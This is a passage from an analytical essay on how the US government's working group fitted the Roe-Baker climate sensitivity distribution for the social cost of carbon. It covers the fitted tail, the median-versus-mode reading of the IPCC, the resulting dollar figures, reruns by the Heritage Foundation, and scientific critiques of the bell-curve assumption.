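In the second row, for example, subtracting the mean from 0.60 and dividing by the standard deviation gives −0.109, and 45.7 percent of a normal distribution lies below that point. Truncation keeps 92.1 percent of the curve, so the share of the truncated distribution below that point is 45.7 ÷ 92.1, or 49.6 percent, very close to the half that should lie below the median. The likely range contains 79.4 − 12.6 = 66.8 percent, about two-thirds. About 13 percent lies below 2 degrees and about 21 percent above 4.5.

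The cut removes about 8 percent of the original bell curve. Roughly 6 percentage points correspond to sensitivities above 10 degrees. The other 2 lie above f = 1, where the climate would run away and the formula produces a negative number. The constraint "none below 0" removes only these 2 points, since the other three curves never go below zero.

The same method gives the 95th percentile. Ninety-five percent of the truncated curve is 0.95 × 92.1 = 87.5 percent of the original curve. The value of f with that share of the original curve below it is 1.151 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.62 + 1.151 × 0.184 = 0.832. ECS is then 1.2 ÷ (1 − 0.832), or about 7.1 degrees.

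The remaining figures also match closely. The reconstructed curve has a mode of 2.34 degrees, a mean of 3.50 and a 90th percentile of 5.85, while the group's table lists 2.34, 3.50 and 5.86. The largest gap among the percentiles is at the 5th, which is 1.74 in the reconstruction and 1.72 in the table.

The values 0.62 and 0.184 are reconstructed, because the group's description of the fit doesn't give a mean or standard deviation for f. The description of *MimiIWG* doesn't include them either. *MimiIWG* is a replication, by the research institute Resources for the Future, of the models in the version the government used in 2016. It stores the finished distribution as a list of sensitivities and their probabilities, in a spreadsheet whose file name is dated 23 November 2009, about three months before the government published its values for the social cost of carbon.

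Soden and Held found a mean of 0.62 in climate models, but with a standard deviation of 0.13. A bell curve with those figures, also cut off at 10 degrees, would put 78 percent of the probability between 2 and 4.5 degrees and have a 95th percentile of 6.3 degrees. A probability of 78 percent would also count as "likely" on the IPCC's scale. The group's curve is wider because the group set the probability of that range at two-thirds, the minimum for "likely".

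A Monte Carlo run repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. To use the distribution in one, the computer draws a value of f from the bell curve, discards it if it exceeds 0.88, and otherwise converts it into a sensitivity. Drawing from a stored list of sensitivities and their probabilities is equivalent. A draw of 0.50 gives an ECS of 2.4 degrees, and a draw of 0.80 gives 6 degrees. Resources for the Future says its replication uses 10,000 draws by default. PAGE normally calculates ECS from the climate's short-term response, so the group had to override that calculation to give all three models the same distribution.

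### Why the group chose the Roe-Baker curve

The Interagency Working Group gave two reasons for choosing the Roe-Baker distribution. One was that, of the four candidates, only Roe-Baker is based on a theory of how the climate responds to greenhouse gases. The group described the other three as mathematical functions that people choose for their simplicity, convenience and general shape.

The theory needs three assumptions: that warming without feedbacks is 1.2 degrees, that the feedbacks are proportional to the change in surface temperature, and that uncertainty about f follows a normal distribution. The group reported wide agreement on the 1.2 degrees and called the other two assumptions common. Roe and Baker adopted the normal distribution because it was standard practice and made the analysis easier, and they noted that the general features of their result don't depend on it. So the physics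 gives a good reason to expect a long upper tail, but it doesn't determine how much probability the tail contains.

Roe and Baker fitted their curve to published distributions from half a dozen studies with different methods. Most of the fits were close, which is evidence that the curve describes the literature. But the fits needed very different inputs, with the mean of f ranging from 0.15 to 0.86 and the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.35. The curve is therefore useful as a common form for these results, but an analyst can't use it to decide which of them to believe.

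Climate scientists raised a similar caution on their blog RealClimate when the paper appeared. They agreed that high sensitivities are hard to rule out, and pointed to papers from 1984 and 1988 with essentially the same result. But they warned that the new paper did not make extreme warming any more probable than before. Combining evidence, as Annan and Hargreaves had done, might show that the tail is thinner. The Eocene, a very warm period tens of millions of years ago, is a reason not to cut the tail off altogether, because a modest increase in f could explain warmth that climate models struggle to reproduce.

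The group also chose the Roe-Baker curve because of the size of its tail. The IPCC had put no number on the high values that "cannot be excluded", so the group compared the candidate curves with earlier research. The 95th percentiles of 21 studies that Newbold and Daigneault had collected had a mean and median of 7.2 degrees. Those of nine distributions in AR4, which the IPCC had cut off at 10 degrees, had a mean of 7.5 and a median of 7.9. The Roe-Baker curve's 95th percentile was 7.1, much closer to these figures than those of the other three candidates, which ranged from 5.2 to 6.0.

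The values behind the average of 7.2 vary widely. In a March 2009 draft, Newbold and Daigneault list 28 ranges from the 21 studies, since some reported more than one. The upper ends range from 3.0 degrees, in a study that tried to separate the effects of aerosols and greenhouse gases, to 14.2, and one study found no upper limit. The kinds of evidence also differ, and include estimates from single volcanic eruptions, a survey of 16 experts, and the 1979 range of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, which Newbold and Daigneault treated as the middle half of a distribution.

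The upper tail of the combined distribution depends on how much the studies overlap. Newbold and Daigneault worked out two extreme cases. If all the studies used the same data and differed only in their models, an analyst should average their probability curves, which gives a 95th percentile of 7.45 degrees. If each study had its own independent data, the analyst should multiply the curves together. Values that are improbable in any one study then become very improbable in the combined distribution, and the 95th percentile falls to 2.43 degrees. They thought the truth lay somewhere in between, and that most climate scientists would accept something much closer to the average. The working group's benchmark of 7.2 degrees is also close to the averaged result. It reflects the uncertainty in a typical study and doesn't account for what the studies might show together.

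The group's distribution gives ECS an almost 99 percent chance of exceeding 1.5 degrees, while the IPCC had said only that the chance was more than 90 percent. The two figures are compatible, but the group acknowledged that its distribution implies more confidence than the IPCC had expressed that ECS is not very low. The difference arises because a curve that falls slowly on the right and still has its median at 3 degrees has to fall quickly on the left.

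### Median, mean or mode?

The working group quoted AR4's "most likely value of about 3 °C" and read it as the median. In a footnote, the group admitted that "most likely" strictly means the mode. But it argued that in common usage the phrase could refer to the mode, the median or the mean, and that the IPCC had not specified which.

On the Roe-Baker curve the mode is lowest, the median is in the middle and the mean is highest, at 2.34, 3.00 and 3.50 degrees in the final version. Requiring the mean to be 3 therefore pulls the whole distribution down, and requiring the mode to be 3 pushes it up. The group tried both:

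| Which value is set to 3 degrees | Resulting 95th percentile |
|---|---|
| Mean | 5.6 |
| Median | 7.1 |
| Mode | 8.6 |

The reading of two words thus moves the 95th percentile by 3 degrees, more than the choice among the four types of curve does.

The group defended the median mainly on the grounds that it gave a plausible 95th percentile, 7.1 degrees. It considered this figure more consistent with the literature and the IPCC's judgements than 5.6 or 8.6 degrees, which were near the lower and upper ends of the range in the literature. The group therefore used the earlier studies' 95th percentiles to help decide how to interpret "most likely" as well as which curve to use.

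The working group also argued from the truncated distributions in AR4 that "about 3" should be read as the median. Their average median was 3.1 degrees and their average mode was 2.3, so the median is the better match if the IPCC's authors had those curves in mind. A Roe-Baker curve with a median of 3 also has a mode close to 2.3. The argument is weaker if the IPCC's authors were thinking of other evidence. For example, the AR4 studies that varied the settings of a single climate model found a most likely value of about 3.2 degrees, and in those studies "most likely value" did mean the mode.

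## How much did the choice of distribution change the dollar figures?

Choosing the Roe-Baker distribution over the other three candidates probably added between one and six dollars to the central value, which came to $21 a tonne. This estimate is rough because the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon published results only for the curve it chose. But its tables are detailed enough to work out how the dollar figure from DICE changes with ECS, and from that to estimate what another curve would have produced.

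### One draw, from degrees to dollars

Suppose the computer draws an ECS of 3 degrees for a run of DICE that uses a 3 percent discount rate and the IMAGE scenario. In that scenario, the world economy grows from $39 trillion in 2000 to $397 trillion in 2100. IMAGE and the other scenarios end in 2100, so the working group extended them to 2300 by assuming that growth in income per person falls steadily to zero.

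The analyst runs DICE with and without a pulse of extra carbon in 2010, using an ECS of 3 degrees both times. DICE uses the ECS to convert carbon dioxide concentrations into temperatures. The discounted difference in damage between the runs gives a price per tonne of carbon, which the analyst multiplies by 12/44 to get a price per tonne of carbon dioxide.

The answer is $31.60. The group didn't report individual draws, but we can infer this one. In the group's runs, ECS was the only random input to DICE, and a higher ECS should mean a higher cost. The median ECS therefore gives the median cost, the 95th percentile of ECS gives the 95th percentile of cost, and so on. The working group published both sets of percentiles:

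| Percentile | ECS in degrees | Cost per tonne in DICE (IMAGE scenario, 3 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1.72 | $14.50 |
| 10th | 1.91 | $17.20 |
| 50th | 3.00 | $31.60 |
| 90th | 5.86 | $61.90 |
| 95th | 7.14 | $70.80 |

The cost rises more slowly as ECS goes up. Each extra degree adds about $13 between 1.72 and 3 degrees, but about $7 between 5.86 and 7.14 degrees. Damages in DICE rise with the square of warming, but the delay in warming and the discounting of later damage more than offset this. The average cost in this scenario, $35.80, is still higher than the median because the ECS distribution has a long upper tail.

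### 150,000 estimates

The group repeated this calculation with 10,000 draws for each of the five scenarios in each of the three models, producing 150,000 estimates at each discount rate (Johnson and Hope, 2012, *The social cost of carbon in U.S. regulatory impact analyses*). In PAGE and FUND, other uncertain inputs also varied from draw to draw.

The scenarios came from a modelling exercise run by Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum. Four assume little or no climate policy and reach 612 to 889 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2100. The fifth stabilises greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The group considered giving the scenarios different probabilities but found too little evidence to do so.

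It then pooled all 150,000 estimates with equal weight. These are the working group's results for a tonne emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars:

| Model | Average at 5% | Average at 3% | Average at 2.5% | 95th percentile at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 9.0 | 28.3 | 42.2 | 42 to 71, depending on the scenario |
| PAGE | 6.5 | 29.8 | 49.3 | 82 to 142 |
| FUND | −1.3 | 6.0 | 13.6 | 19 to 43 |
| All three | 4.7 | 21.4 | 35.1 | 64.9 |

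The bottom row rounds to $5, $21, $35 and $65, the four values the group told agencies to use. Because the weights are equal, the central value is the average of the three models' averages, (28.3 + 29.8 + 6.0) ÷ 3 = 21.4.

The group added the fourth value, $64.90, largely because people may be willing to pay extra to avoid a small chance of a very bad outcome, which an average doesn't reflect. Five percent of the pooled estimates at a 3 percent discount rate are higher than this. An estimate can be high because of the model, the scenario or another random input as well as ECS, so $64.90 is not the cost at the 95th percentile of ECS.

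At a 3 percent discount rate, DICE and PAGE have similar averages but very different distributions. In the IMAGE scenario, the median is $31.60 in DICE and $16.50 in PAGE, while the 99th percentile is $82 in DICE and $327 in PAGE. PAGE's average depends much more on rare, high-cost draws. The top 5 percent of draws account for at least 23 percent of it, compared with about 11 percent in DICE.

FUND has the most extreme draws. Across the three discount rates, the working group's estimates range from −$5,192 to $66,116 a tonne. The highest must have come from FUND at 2.5 percent, because no other set of results has a large enough variance to contain it. That one draw out of 150,000 accounts for 44 cents of the pooled average of $35.10.

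### Why the same curve acts differently in each model

The National Academies explain that the models differ in how quickly the world approaches the warming that ECS implies. In DICE and FUND, a higher ECS also slows the approach to the final temperature. In the group's version of PAGE, the speed is the same for every ECS.

The slowdown is realistic. Doubling carbon dioxide initially traps the same amount of extra energy whether ECS is 3 degrees or 6, so the planet starts warming at the same rate in both cases. With the higher ECS, it has to warm more before its energy is back in balance, which takes longer.

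The National Academies illustrate this with a "one-box" model, which treats the climate as a single store of heat. If the transient climate response is 2 degrees when ECS is 3, it is only 2.8 degrees when ECS is 6. Doubling the eventual warming adds just 40 percent to the warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled.

We can check those numbers. When carbon dioxide rises by 1 percent a year, it doubles in 70 years and the forcing grows in a straight line. The one-box model then gives

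transient response = ECS × [1 − (L ÷ 70) × (1 − e^(−70 ÷ L))],

where L is the lag in years, the time the planet would need to complete about 63 percent of its warming after a sudden change in forcing. In the one-box model, L is proportional to ECS.

| ECS | Lag | Share of the eventual warming reached | Transient response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 years | 66% | 2.0 degrees |
| 6 | 50 years | 46% | 2.8 degrees |
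| 6, with the lag held fixed | 25 years | 66% | 4.0 degrees |

The last row shows what happens in a model like the group's PAGE, where the lag doesn't depend on ECS. The transient response doubles when ECS doubles, and high draws cause severe warming within decades instead of centuries. This helps explain why the National Academies report that temperatures in PAGE respond most strongly to ECS. They respond least in FUND. In DICE, the cold deep ocean also slows warming by drawing heat away from the surface.

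Timing matters because discounting gives most of the weight to the early decades. In DICE, according to the working group, years with warming of 3 degrees or less account for about 45 percent of the social cost of carbon at a 2.5 percent discount rate, about 55 percent at 3 percent, and about 80 percent at 5 percent. A high ECS therefore makes less difference when the discount rate is high. The cost at the 95th percentile of ECS is 2.4 times the median cost at a 2.5 percent rate and 1.9 times at 5 percent.

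ECS matters even less in more detailed climate models. According to the National Academies, a pulse of carbon dioxide in those models causes nearly all its warming within about a decade, and the temperature then stays roughly level for a century. The oceans are still warming, which would raise the surface temperature, but the oceans and land also absorb carbon dioxide, which offsets the rise. The warming from one extra tonne therefore depends mainly on the transient response. ECS chiefly affects how warm the world will already be a century or more from now, and so how much harm a little extra warming does.

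The National Academies describe a study by Otto and colleagues that compared the value of learning the transient response with the value of learning ECS. If damage rises as the square of warming and the discount rate is at least about one percentage point above the growth rate of consumption, knowing the transient response narrows the range for the social cost of carbon more than knowing ECS does. With a lower discount rate and steeper damages, ECS matters more. The National Academies judged that the transient response mattered more than ECS in the working group's calculations, even at a discount rate of 2.5 percent, because the group assumed slow economic growth after 2100.

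### What the tail adds

A toy case shows how strongly the tail could affect the result if nothing held it back. Suppose that damage equals the square of ECS, with no lag and no discounting. The table compares three of the group's candidate curves, setting the damage at 3 degrees to 1:

| Curve | 95th percentile of ECS | Damage at that percentile | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe-Baker | 7.14 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
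| Log-normal | 5.97 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Weibull | 5.17 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Damage at the 95th percentile is 5.7 times the damage at 3 degrees with the Roe-Baker curve and 4.0 times with the log-normal. Average damage differs less between the curves because most draws come from the middle of the distribution, where the curves are similar. The Roe-Baker average is about 19 percent higher than the log-normal average and 38 percent higher than the Weibull average. The top 5 percent of draws account for nearly a quarter of the Roe-Baker average.

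In DICE the differences are smaller. The percentiles give the cost at each ECS, so we can weight those costs by a different curve. DICE's average over the five scenarios is $28.30 at a 3 percent discount rate. The log-normal curve would lower it by about 6 percent, and the Weibull by about 13 percent. The 95th percentile would fall further, by about 12 percent with the log-normal and 22 percent with the Weibull.

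PAGE should be closer to the toy case, because its lag doesn't grow with ECS. If the true effect on the pooled average lies somewhere between DICE and the toy case, the central value would have been $18 to $20 with the log-normal curve and $16 to $19 with the Weibull, instead of $21. The value could fall outside these ranges, because in some of PAGE's draws damage rises with the cube of warming, which would make the difference larger, and FUND might respond less than DICE does.

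### Reruns with other distributions

Other researchers have rerun the models with a new ECS distribution and changed nothing else. Most of these studies come from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington that wants the government to stop using the social cost of carbon in regulation. The distributions in these studies differ from the government's by much more than the four candidate curves differ from one another. They shift the whole curve, including its middle, toward lower sensitivity.

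*Empirically Constrained Climate Sensitivity and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Dayaratna, McKitrick and Kreutzer, 2017) used a distribution based on the observed rate at which the oceans take up heat. This lowered the average social cost of carbon by 40 to 50 percent in DICE and by more than 80 percent in FUND. Two of the three authors worked at the Heritage Foundation when the working paper came out in 2016.

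They object that the distributions in these models come from climate simulations and lack an empirical basis. That poorly describes the working group's curve, which the group fitted to an IPCC range based partly on observed warming, volcanic eruptions and past climates. Their stronger objection is that a Monte Carlo run can pair an ECS with a rate of ocean heat uptake that doesn't match it, even though the warming observed so far constrains the two together.

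Heritage later tested two of the models behind the EPA's 2023 estimates. Frei, Dayaratna and Gae (2025), in *Calculating the “Social Cost of Carbon” with the GIVE Model*, reran GIVE, which researchers at Resources for the Future and other institutions built. Gae and Dayaratna (2025), in *Social Cost of Carbon*, did the same for DSCIM, from the University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab. Both reports used ECS distributions from two peer-reviewed papers, one by Nic Lewis and one by John Christy and Richard McNider. They also changed the discount rate or the final year of the calculation, which allows a comparison:

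| Assumption | GIVE | DSCIM |
|---|---|---|
| EPA's assumptions, 2% discount rate | $219 | $233 |
| ECS from Lewis | $195 | $97 |
| ECS from Christy and McNider | $80 | $18 |
| Damages counted only to 2150 | $127 | $81 |
| Discount rate of 1.5% | $350 | $387 |
| Discount rate of 2.5% | $145 | $140 |

These are averages for a tonne emitted in 2030. The discount rates are starting points, because the EPA's method lets the rate vary with economic growth.

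The Lewis distribution cuts DSCIM's average by 58 percent but GIVE's by only 11 percent, even though GIVE's median falls by a third. Frei and colleagues attribute this to the skewed distribution of the results, and their figures suggest that one extreme draw could be responsible. With the Lewis distribution, the standard deviation in GIVE rises from $155 to $4,782, while 95 percent of the draws are still below about $353. A single draw of roughly $478,000 a tonne among the 10,000 would be enough to cause this, and would add $48 to the average. Without it, the average would be about $147, which is a third lower than under the EPA's assumptions and matches the fall in the median.

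If that is right, a single outlier hides most of the effect of the new distribution. An analyst who reports only an average should therefore check how many draws it depends on.

The reruns show that moving the middle of the ECS distribution can change the social cost of carbon a great deal, but not which distribution is right. Both replacements are lower than the EPA's, and neither report includes a higher one. The Heritage Foundation's *Loaded DICE*, an earlier rerun of DICE, was more cautious because it used the distribution from the newer studies that was closest in shape to the government's.

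Frei and colleagues conclude that GIVE is too easy to manipulate to guide policy. But a tonne of carbon dioxide does less harm if the world warms less, so a good model should respond to ECS. The large differences in the dollar figures are a reason to examine the evidence for each distribution carefully.

### Compared with discount rates and damages

The working group's results let us compare the effects of the main inputs. In each row below, one input changes and the rest stay the same. The DICE figures for ECS and for the shape of its curve are averages over the five scenarios, and the last row uses the estimate above.

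| What changes | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ECS, from the 5th to the 95th percentile (DICE, 3%) | $12 | $56 | 4.8 |
| Discount rate, from 5% to 2.5% (DICE) | $9 | $42 | 4.7 |
| Discount rate, from 5% to 2.5% (all models) | $5 | $35 | 7.5 |
| Model, from FUND to PAGE (3%) | $6 | $30 | 5.0 |
| Scenario, from MERGE to IMAGE (DICE, 3%) | $22 | $36 | 1.6 |
| Shape of the ECS curve, from Weibull to Roe-Baker (DICE, 3%) | $25 | $28 | 1.1 |

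In DICE, the true value of ECS matters about as much as the discount rate. The shape of the ECS distribution matters far less, because the group averaged over ECS and all four distributions have the same median and the same probability in the likely range. The group did not average over discount rates, so changing the rate has its full effect on the published value.

The group's three discount rates also cover only part of the debate. Laurie Johnson, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and Chris Hope, who created PAGE, recalculated the values with lower rates, which they considered more appropriate for damage to future generations. Their results ranged from about $55 to over $250, or 2.6 to more than 12 times the central $21. They came to the question from the opposite side to Heritage, but both sides found that the discount rate has a very large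 effect.

Damage functions are harder to compare because the models also differ in their treatment of the climate. Even for modest warming, according to the working group, damages in FUND are well below the 5th percentile of those in PAGE, while damages in DICE are about equal to PAGE's 95th percentile. Modellers usually set the damage function using studies of moderate warming, around 2.5 degrees for DICE, and assume that damage keeps rising as some power of the temperature. A draw of 7 degrees from the upper tail of the ECS distribution therefore leads to warming for which modellers have almost no evidence about damage. The tail would matter much more if damages at those temperatures were worse than the modellers assume.

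The models also share assumptions that a comparison between them can't test. Moyer, Woolley and colleagues (2013), in *Climate impacts on economic growth as drivers of uncertainty*, used DICE and traced the fairly narrow range of the group's values to one such assumption, that climate damage can take a large share of economic output in a given year but barely slows long-run growth. If warming did slow growth, the losses would compound, and this would change the values far more than any choice among the four ECS curves.

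## Was the fitted distribution a fair reading of the IPCC?

The fitted distribution is compatible with nearly everything the IPCC wrote about climate sensitivity, but much of its content did not come from the IPCC. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon wrote that it had calibrated the four candidate curves "to be consistent with" the IPCC's statement, which is broadly accurate. Shortly afterwards it listed "three constraints from the IPCC", none of which the IPCC had stated in that form: a median of 3 degrees, a two-thirds probability between 2 and 4.5, and no probability below 0 or above 10.

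### "Likely" and "most likely"

The IPCC gave the range from 2 to 4.5 degrees a probability of more than 66 percent. The working group knew that this was a minimum, since it quoted the definition in a footnote, but it fitted its curves to exactly two-thirds. Here are three Roe-Baker curves with the same median of 3 degrees and the same limit of 10, and with different amounts of probability in the likely range:

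| Probability of 2 to 4.5 degrees | Probability above 4.5 | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 21% | 7.1 |
| 80% | 14% | 5.9 |
| 90% | 8% | 4.9 |

All three curves count as "likely" on the IPCC's scale, yet their 95th percentiles differ by more than 2 degrees. The dollar figures differ less. Reweighting the DICE costs from the IMAGE scenario lowers their average by roughly 4 percent under the second curve and 7 percent under the third.

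In the group's defence, any higher figure would have claimed more confidence than the IPCC had expressed. The IPCC also suspected that most of the individual studies' ranges were too narrow. But the minimum isn't a neutral choice, because it leaves as much probability outside the range as the definition allows. The group could have run two or three values and shown the results.

Treating the IPCC's "most likely" value as a median is harder to reconcile with the wording. The fitted curve peaks at 2.34 degrees and makes a value near that peak about 27 percent more probable than a value near 3. If "most likely" is taken literally, the curve has the most likely value wrong.

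But experienced readers disagreed about what the phrase meant. Weitzman treated it as a median. In *Climate Change Policy*, the MIT economist Robert Pindyck (2013) wrote that the IPCC had found an "expected value" of 2.5 to 3 degrees, which would make it a mean. The mean of the group's curve is 3.5 degrees. The group's reading would also have been easier to defend if it had quoted the IPCC's summary for officials, which uses the term "best estimate", instead of the chapter, which uses "most likely value", because a median is a good best estimate.

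The literal reading, which sets the mode to 3 degrees, would also have made the upper tail fatter. The group calculated that it would raise the 95th percentile from 7.1 to 8.6 degrees. By departing from the plain meaning of the text, the group therefore lowered its estimate of the social cost of carbon.

### Almost 99 percent above 1.5 degrees

The IPCC judged it "very likely" (more than 90 percent probable) that climate sensitivity is above 1.5 degrees. The group's curve put the probability at 98.7 percent, just short of "virtually certain", and the group acknowledged the mismatch.

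The group used the IPCC's minimum probability for the likely range, but its probability here was far above the minimum. Nobody chose this second number, which followed from the shape of the curve.

The error, if it is one, has little effect on the estimated social cost of carbon, because low sensitivities cause little damage. Moving 9 percent of the probability from around 2 degrees to around 1.2 would lower the DICE average in the IMAGE scenario by about $1, from about $36, if costs keep falling at the same rate below the lowest published percentile.

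### The limit at 10 degrees

The group cited the chapter on observations in the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) for its limit of 10 degrees. The IPCC had cut the curves off there only to compare them on one graph, and had not concluded that ECS could not exceed 10 degrees. Some of the studies had found 95th percentiles above 10.

The group needed a limit because the Roe-Baker distribution has an infinite average without one. William Nordhaus, who built DICE, argued that data on past climates provide a secure but relatively high upper bound. He was replying to Weitzman, whose argument comes below. That evidence supports having a limit, but not 10 in particular.

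The next table shows how the results change when the limit changes but the curve keeps its median of 3 degrees and two-thirds of its probability in the likely range. The last column uses the earlier toy case, in which damage is proportional to the square of ECS and equals 1 at 3 degrees.

| Limit in degrees | Mean | 95th percentile | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 8.3 | 2.2 |
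| 50 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 3.1 |

As the upper limit rises, the mean and the 95th percentile rise slowly, but average damage nearly doubles. Far out in the tail, the probability density falls as 1 ÷ T² while damage rises as T², so each further degree adds a similar amount to expected damage, and the total keeps growing as the limit is raised. In this toy case, the estimate of expected damage therefore depends largely on the limit the analyst picks.

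### A tail without a number

The group acknowledged that the IPCC had made "no quantitative judgment" about values well above 4.5 degrees, so it compared its candidate distributions with earlier studies, whose 95th percentiles averaged 7.2 or 7.5 degrees.

That benchmark has a weakness, because the curves in AR4's graph rest on uniform priors, which favour high values. AR4's table of results also lists three results under the heading of non-uniform priors. One used expert opinion and found a 95th percentile of 4.7 degrees. The other two combined several kinds of evidence and found 4.5 and 6.2. Their average is 5.1, which is closer to the 95th percentile of each candidate the group rejected (5.2 to 6.0) than to that of the one it chose.

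Gerard Roe, who co-authored the formula, gave a reason to distrust the lower figures. In *Knowability and no ability in climate projections* (2010), a note for an EPA workshop held nine months after the group published its values, Roe warned that combining evidence works only if the observations are independent and the models don't share errors. Nobody had found an objective way to check either condition, Roe wrote, so the combined estimates ran "an acute risk" of overconfidence. Roe put the chance of an ECS above 4.5 degrees at about 25 percent, slightly higher than the group's 21 percent.

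Weitzman's rough figure was also close to the group's. According to the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, he put the chance of an ECS of 7 degrees or more at 5 percent. These agreements show that the group's tail was within the range of informed opinion in 2010, but they are weak evidence that it was right, because everyone was reading much the same studies.

### Is a bell curve for feedbacks justified?

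The group preferred the Roe-Baker curve mainly because it was based on a theory of feedbacks, which assumes that uncertainty about the feedback factor f follows a normal distribution. That assumption also determines the prior, which is effectively uniform on f.

The final probability of a value is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by how well it explains the data. If scientists measure f with a normal error, the second quantity is a bell curve, and a uniform prior doesn't change its shape.

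A prior that is flat in f isn't flat in ECS. If f is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.88, ECS runs from 1.2 to 10 degrees, but only a sixth of the probability lies above 4.5 degrees. A flat prior on ECS from 0 to 10 puts 55 percent above 4.5. This is why, as the IPCC noted, studies with a flat prior on feedbacks favour smaller sensitivities and tend to give narrower ranges.

The satellite study by Forster and Gregory shows the effect. They estimated that the planet loses 2.3 more watts per square metre to space for each degree of warming, give or take 1.4. This quantity is proportional to 1 − f, so if the error in one is normally distributed, the error in the other is too. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds 3.7 watts per square metre. Dividing that by the two ends of the range, 3.7 and 0.9, gives an ECS of 1.0 to 4.1 degrees. With a uniform prior on ECS, the top of the range was 14.2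 degrees.

The working group used a formula whose built-in prior gives more weight to low values, and judged the fitted curve's tail against studies whose priors mostly gave more weight to high ones. Neither prior is neutral, but mixing them makes it hard to say what the curve represents.

#### Hannart and colleagues

Roe and Baker had claimed that better knowledge of feedbacks would do little to narrow the range for ECS. In *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009) called this a mathematical artefact. They pointed out that Roe and Baker had measured uncertainty in f by its standard deviation, but uncertainty in ECS by the probability of a value between 4.5 and 8 degrees.

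The probability of landing in a fixed interval to one side of the centre is a poor measure of spread. For any continuous quantity, this probability is near zero when the spread is tiny, rises as the spread grows, levels off, and then falls as more of the distribution lands beyond the interval. Hannart and colleagues found that with a mean f of 0.65, the probability stays between 18 and 20 percent as the standard deviation goes from 0.10 to 0.20, which is where it levels off.

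They proposed ordinary measures of spread instead. For small errors, the spread of ECS is about 1.2 ÷ (1 − f)² times the spread of f, or 9.8 times when f is 0.65, so halving the spread of f roughly halves the spread of ECS. When the standard deviation of f falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the interquartile range of ECS, which contains the middle half of the distribution, narrows from 3.1 degrees (about 2.5 to 5.6) to 1.4 degrees (about 2.9 to 4.2).

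This criticism is correct about the measure of uncertainty, but it gives little reason to doubt the working group's curve. Hannart and colleagues accepted the formula for the sake of argument and agreed that feedbacks amplify small errors into large ones. They disputed what Roe and Baker concluded about the value of further research.

They also note in their appendix that cutting a normal distribution off at f = 1 changes its mean and standard deviation and makes it lopsided, so it is no longer normal. The group made a more severe cut, at 0.88. In the reconstructed fit, this lowers the mean of f from 0.62 to 0.59 and the standard deviation from 0.184 to 0.16. The distribution of f that went into the models was therefore not quite normal, although the theory that set the Roe-Baker curve apart from its rivals assumes that it is.

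#### James Annan's objection

Annan accepted that a bell curve for f produces a skewed curve for ECS, but disagreed that a large tail was therefore inevitable. Since 1979, scientists had observed three decades of steady warming and short periods of cooling after two major volcanic eruptions, and satellites had measured the planet's energy balance. Most of this evidence matched what a moderate sensitivity would produce, and the satellite data pointed to a low one. Annan thought the published tails were long because researchers started from uniform priors and considered one small part of the evidence at a time. The test was whether anyone could take all the evidence into account and still get a substantial tail.

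The objection applies to the group's benchmark as well as to the formula, because the benchmark describes a typical study rather than the evidence as a whole.

#### Roe and Armour's defence

Roe and Armour (2011), in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, defended both the bell curve and the skew. The total feedback, f, is the sum of many separate feedbacks, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution. They also showed that the energy budget supports this shape. The warming so far is well measured, and most of the uncertainty lies in the forcing, whose error is roughly symmetrical. Since forcing and feedbacks must together account for the observed warming, the uncertainty in f should be roughly symmetrical too.

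To measure skew, they divided the distance from the median to the 95th percentile by the distance from the 5th percentile to the median. A symmetrical curve has a ratio of 1. The ratio was 6.0 for an estimate from observed warming and 4.0 for one from the feedbacks in climate models. Lowering the first ratio to 2 would require cutting the uncertainty in the forcing from 0.55 to 0.21 watts per square metre, and lowering it to 1 would require cutting that uncertainty more than a hundredfold.

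The same measure can be applied to the working group's four candidates, using the percentiles it published:

| Curve | Skew |
|---|---|
| Roe-Baker | 3.2 |
| Log-normal | 2.0 |
| Gamma | 1.6 |
| Weibull | 1.2 |

This is better support for the group's choice than the group offered. The Weibull curve is almost symmetrical, which is hard to reconcile with the physics. The case against the log-normal is less clear, because Roe and Armour agreed with Annan that combining several lines of evidence could in principle produce a narrower and less skewed curve. But like Roe in his workshop note, they doubted that anyone could establish how independent those lines were.

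The upward skew is therefore well supported, but the thickness of the tail remains unsettled. Roe and Armour considered arguments about such details of the curve's shape unimportant, because the highest temperatures would take thousands of years to arrive.

### Weitzman: the cutoff removes what matters most

Economists criticized the distribution for opposite reasons. Weitzman's work implies that a distribution with a cutoff can leave out the most important part of the problem.

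Weitzman's *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) compares how fast probabilities fall with how fast damages rise in the extreme tail. If damages rise faster than probabilities fall, expected damage depends mostly on very unlikely outcomes. The table of limits above makes this comparison for damage that rises as the square of the warming. If damage rose as the cube, the steepest case in PAGE, it would outpace the fall in probabilities.

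The argument goes back to *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009), which explains where fat tails come from. Suppose an analyst knows that a quantity follows a bell curve centered on 3 degrees, but not whether the standard deviation is 1 or 2, which are equally likely. This uncertainty about the curve's width makes the chance of a value above 9 about one in 1,500, nine times the chance under a single bell curve with the same overall variance (about one in 13,500).

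When the width could be any value in a continuous range, the tail can fall only as a power of the temperature. More past data can't solve this problem, because extreme events are too rare to learn much about from past data. Under Weitzman's assumptions about how people value very large losses, the expected loss then has no upper limit, and society should be willing to pay any amount to avoid it. Weitzman called this result the Dismal Theorem.

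Weitzman's lecture slides *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) put the chance of exceeding 8 degrees at 2.7 percent under the Pareto curve described earlier. The group's curve gives a similar figure, 2.9 percent, but it gives no chance of exceeding 10 degrees, while the Pareto curve gives 1.4 percent.

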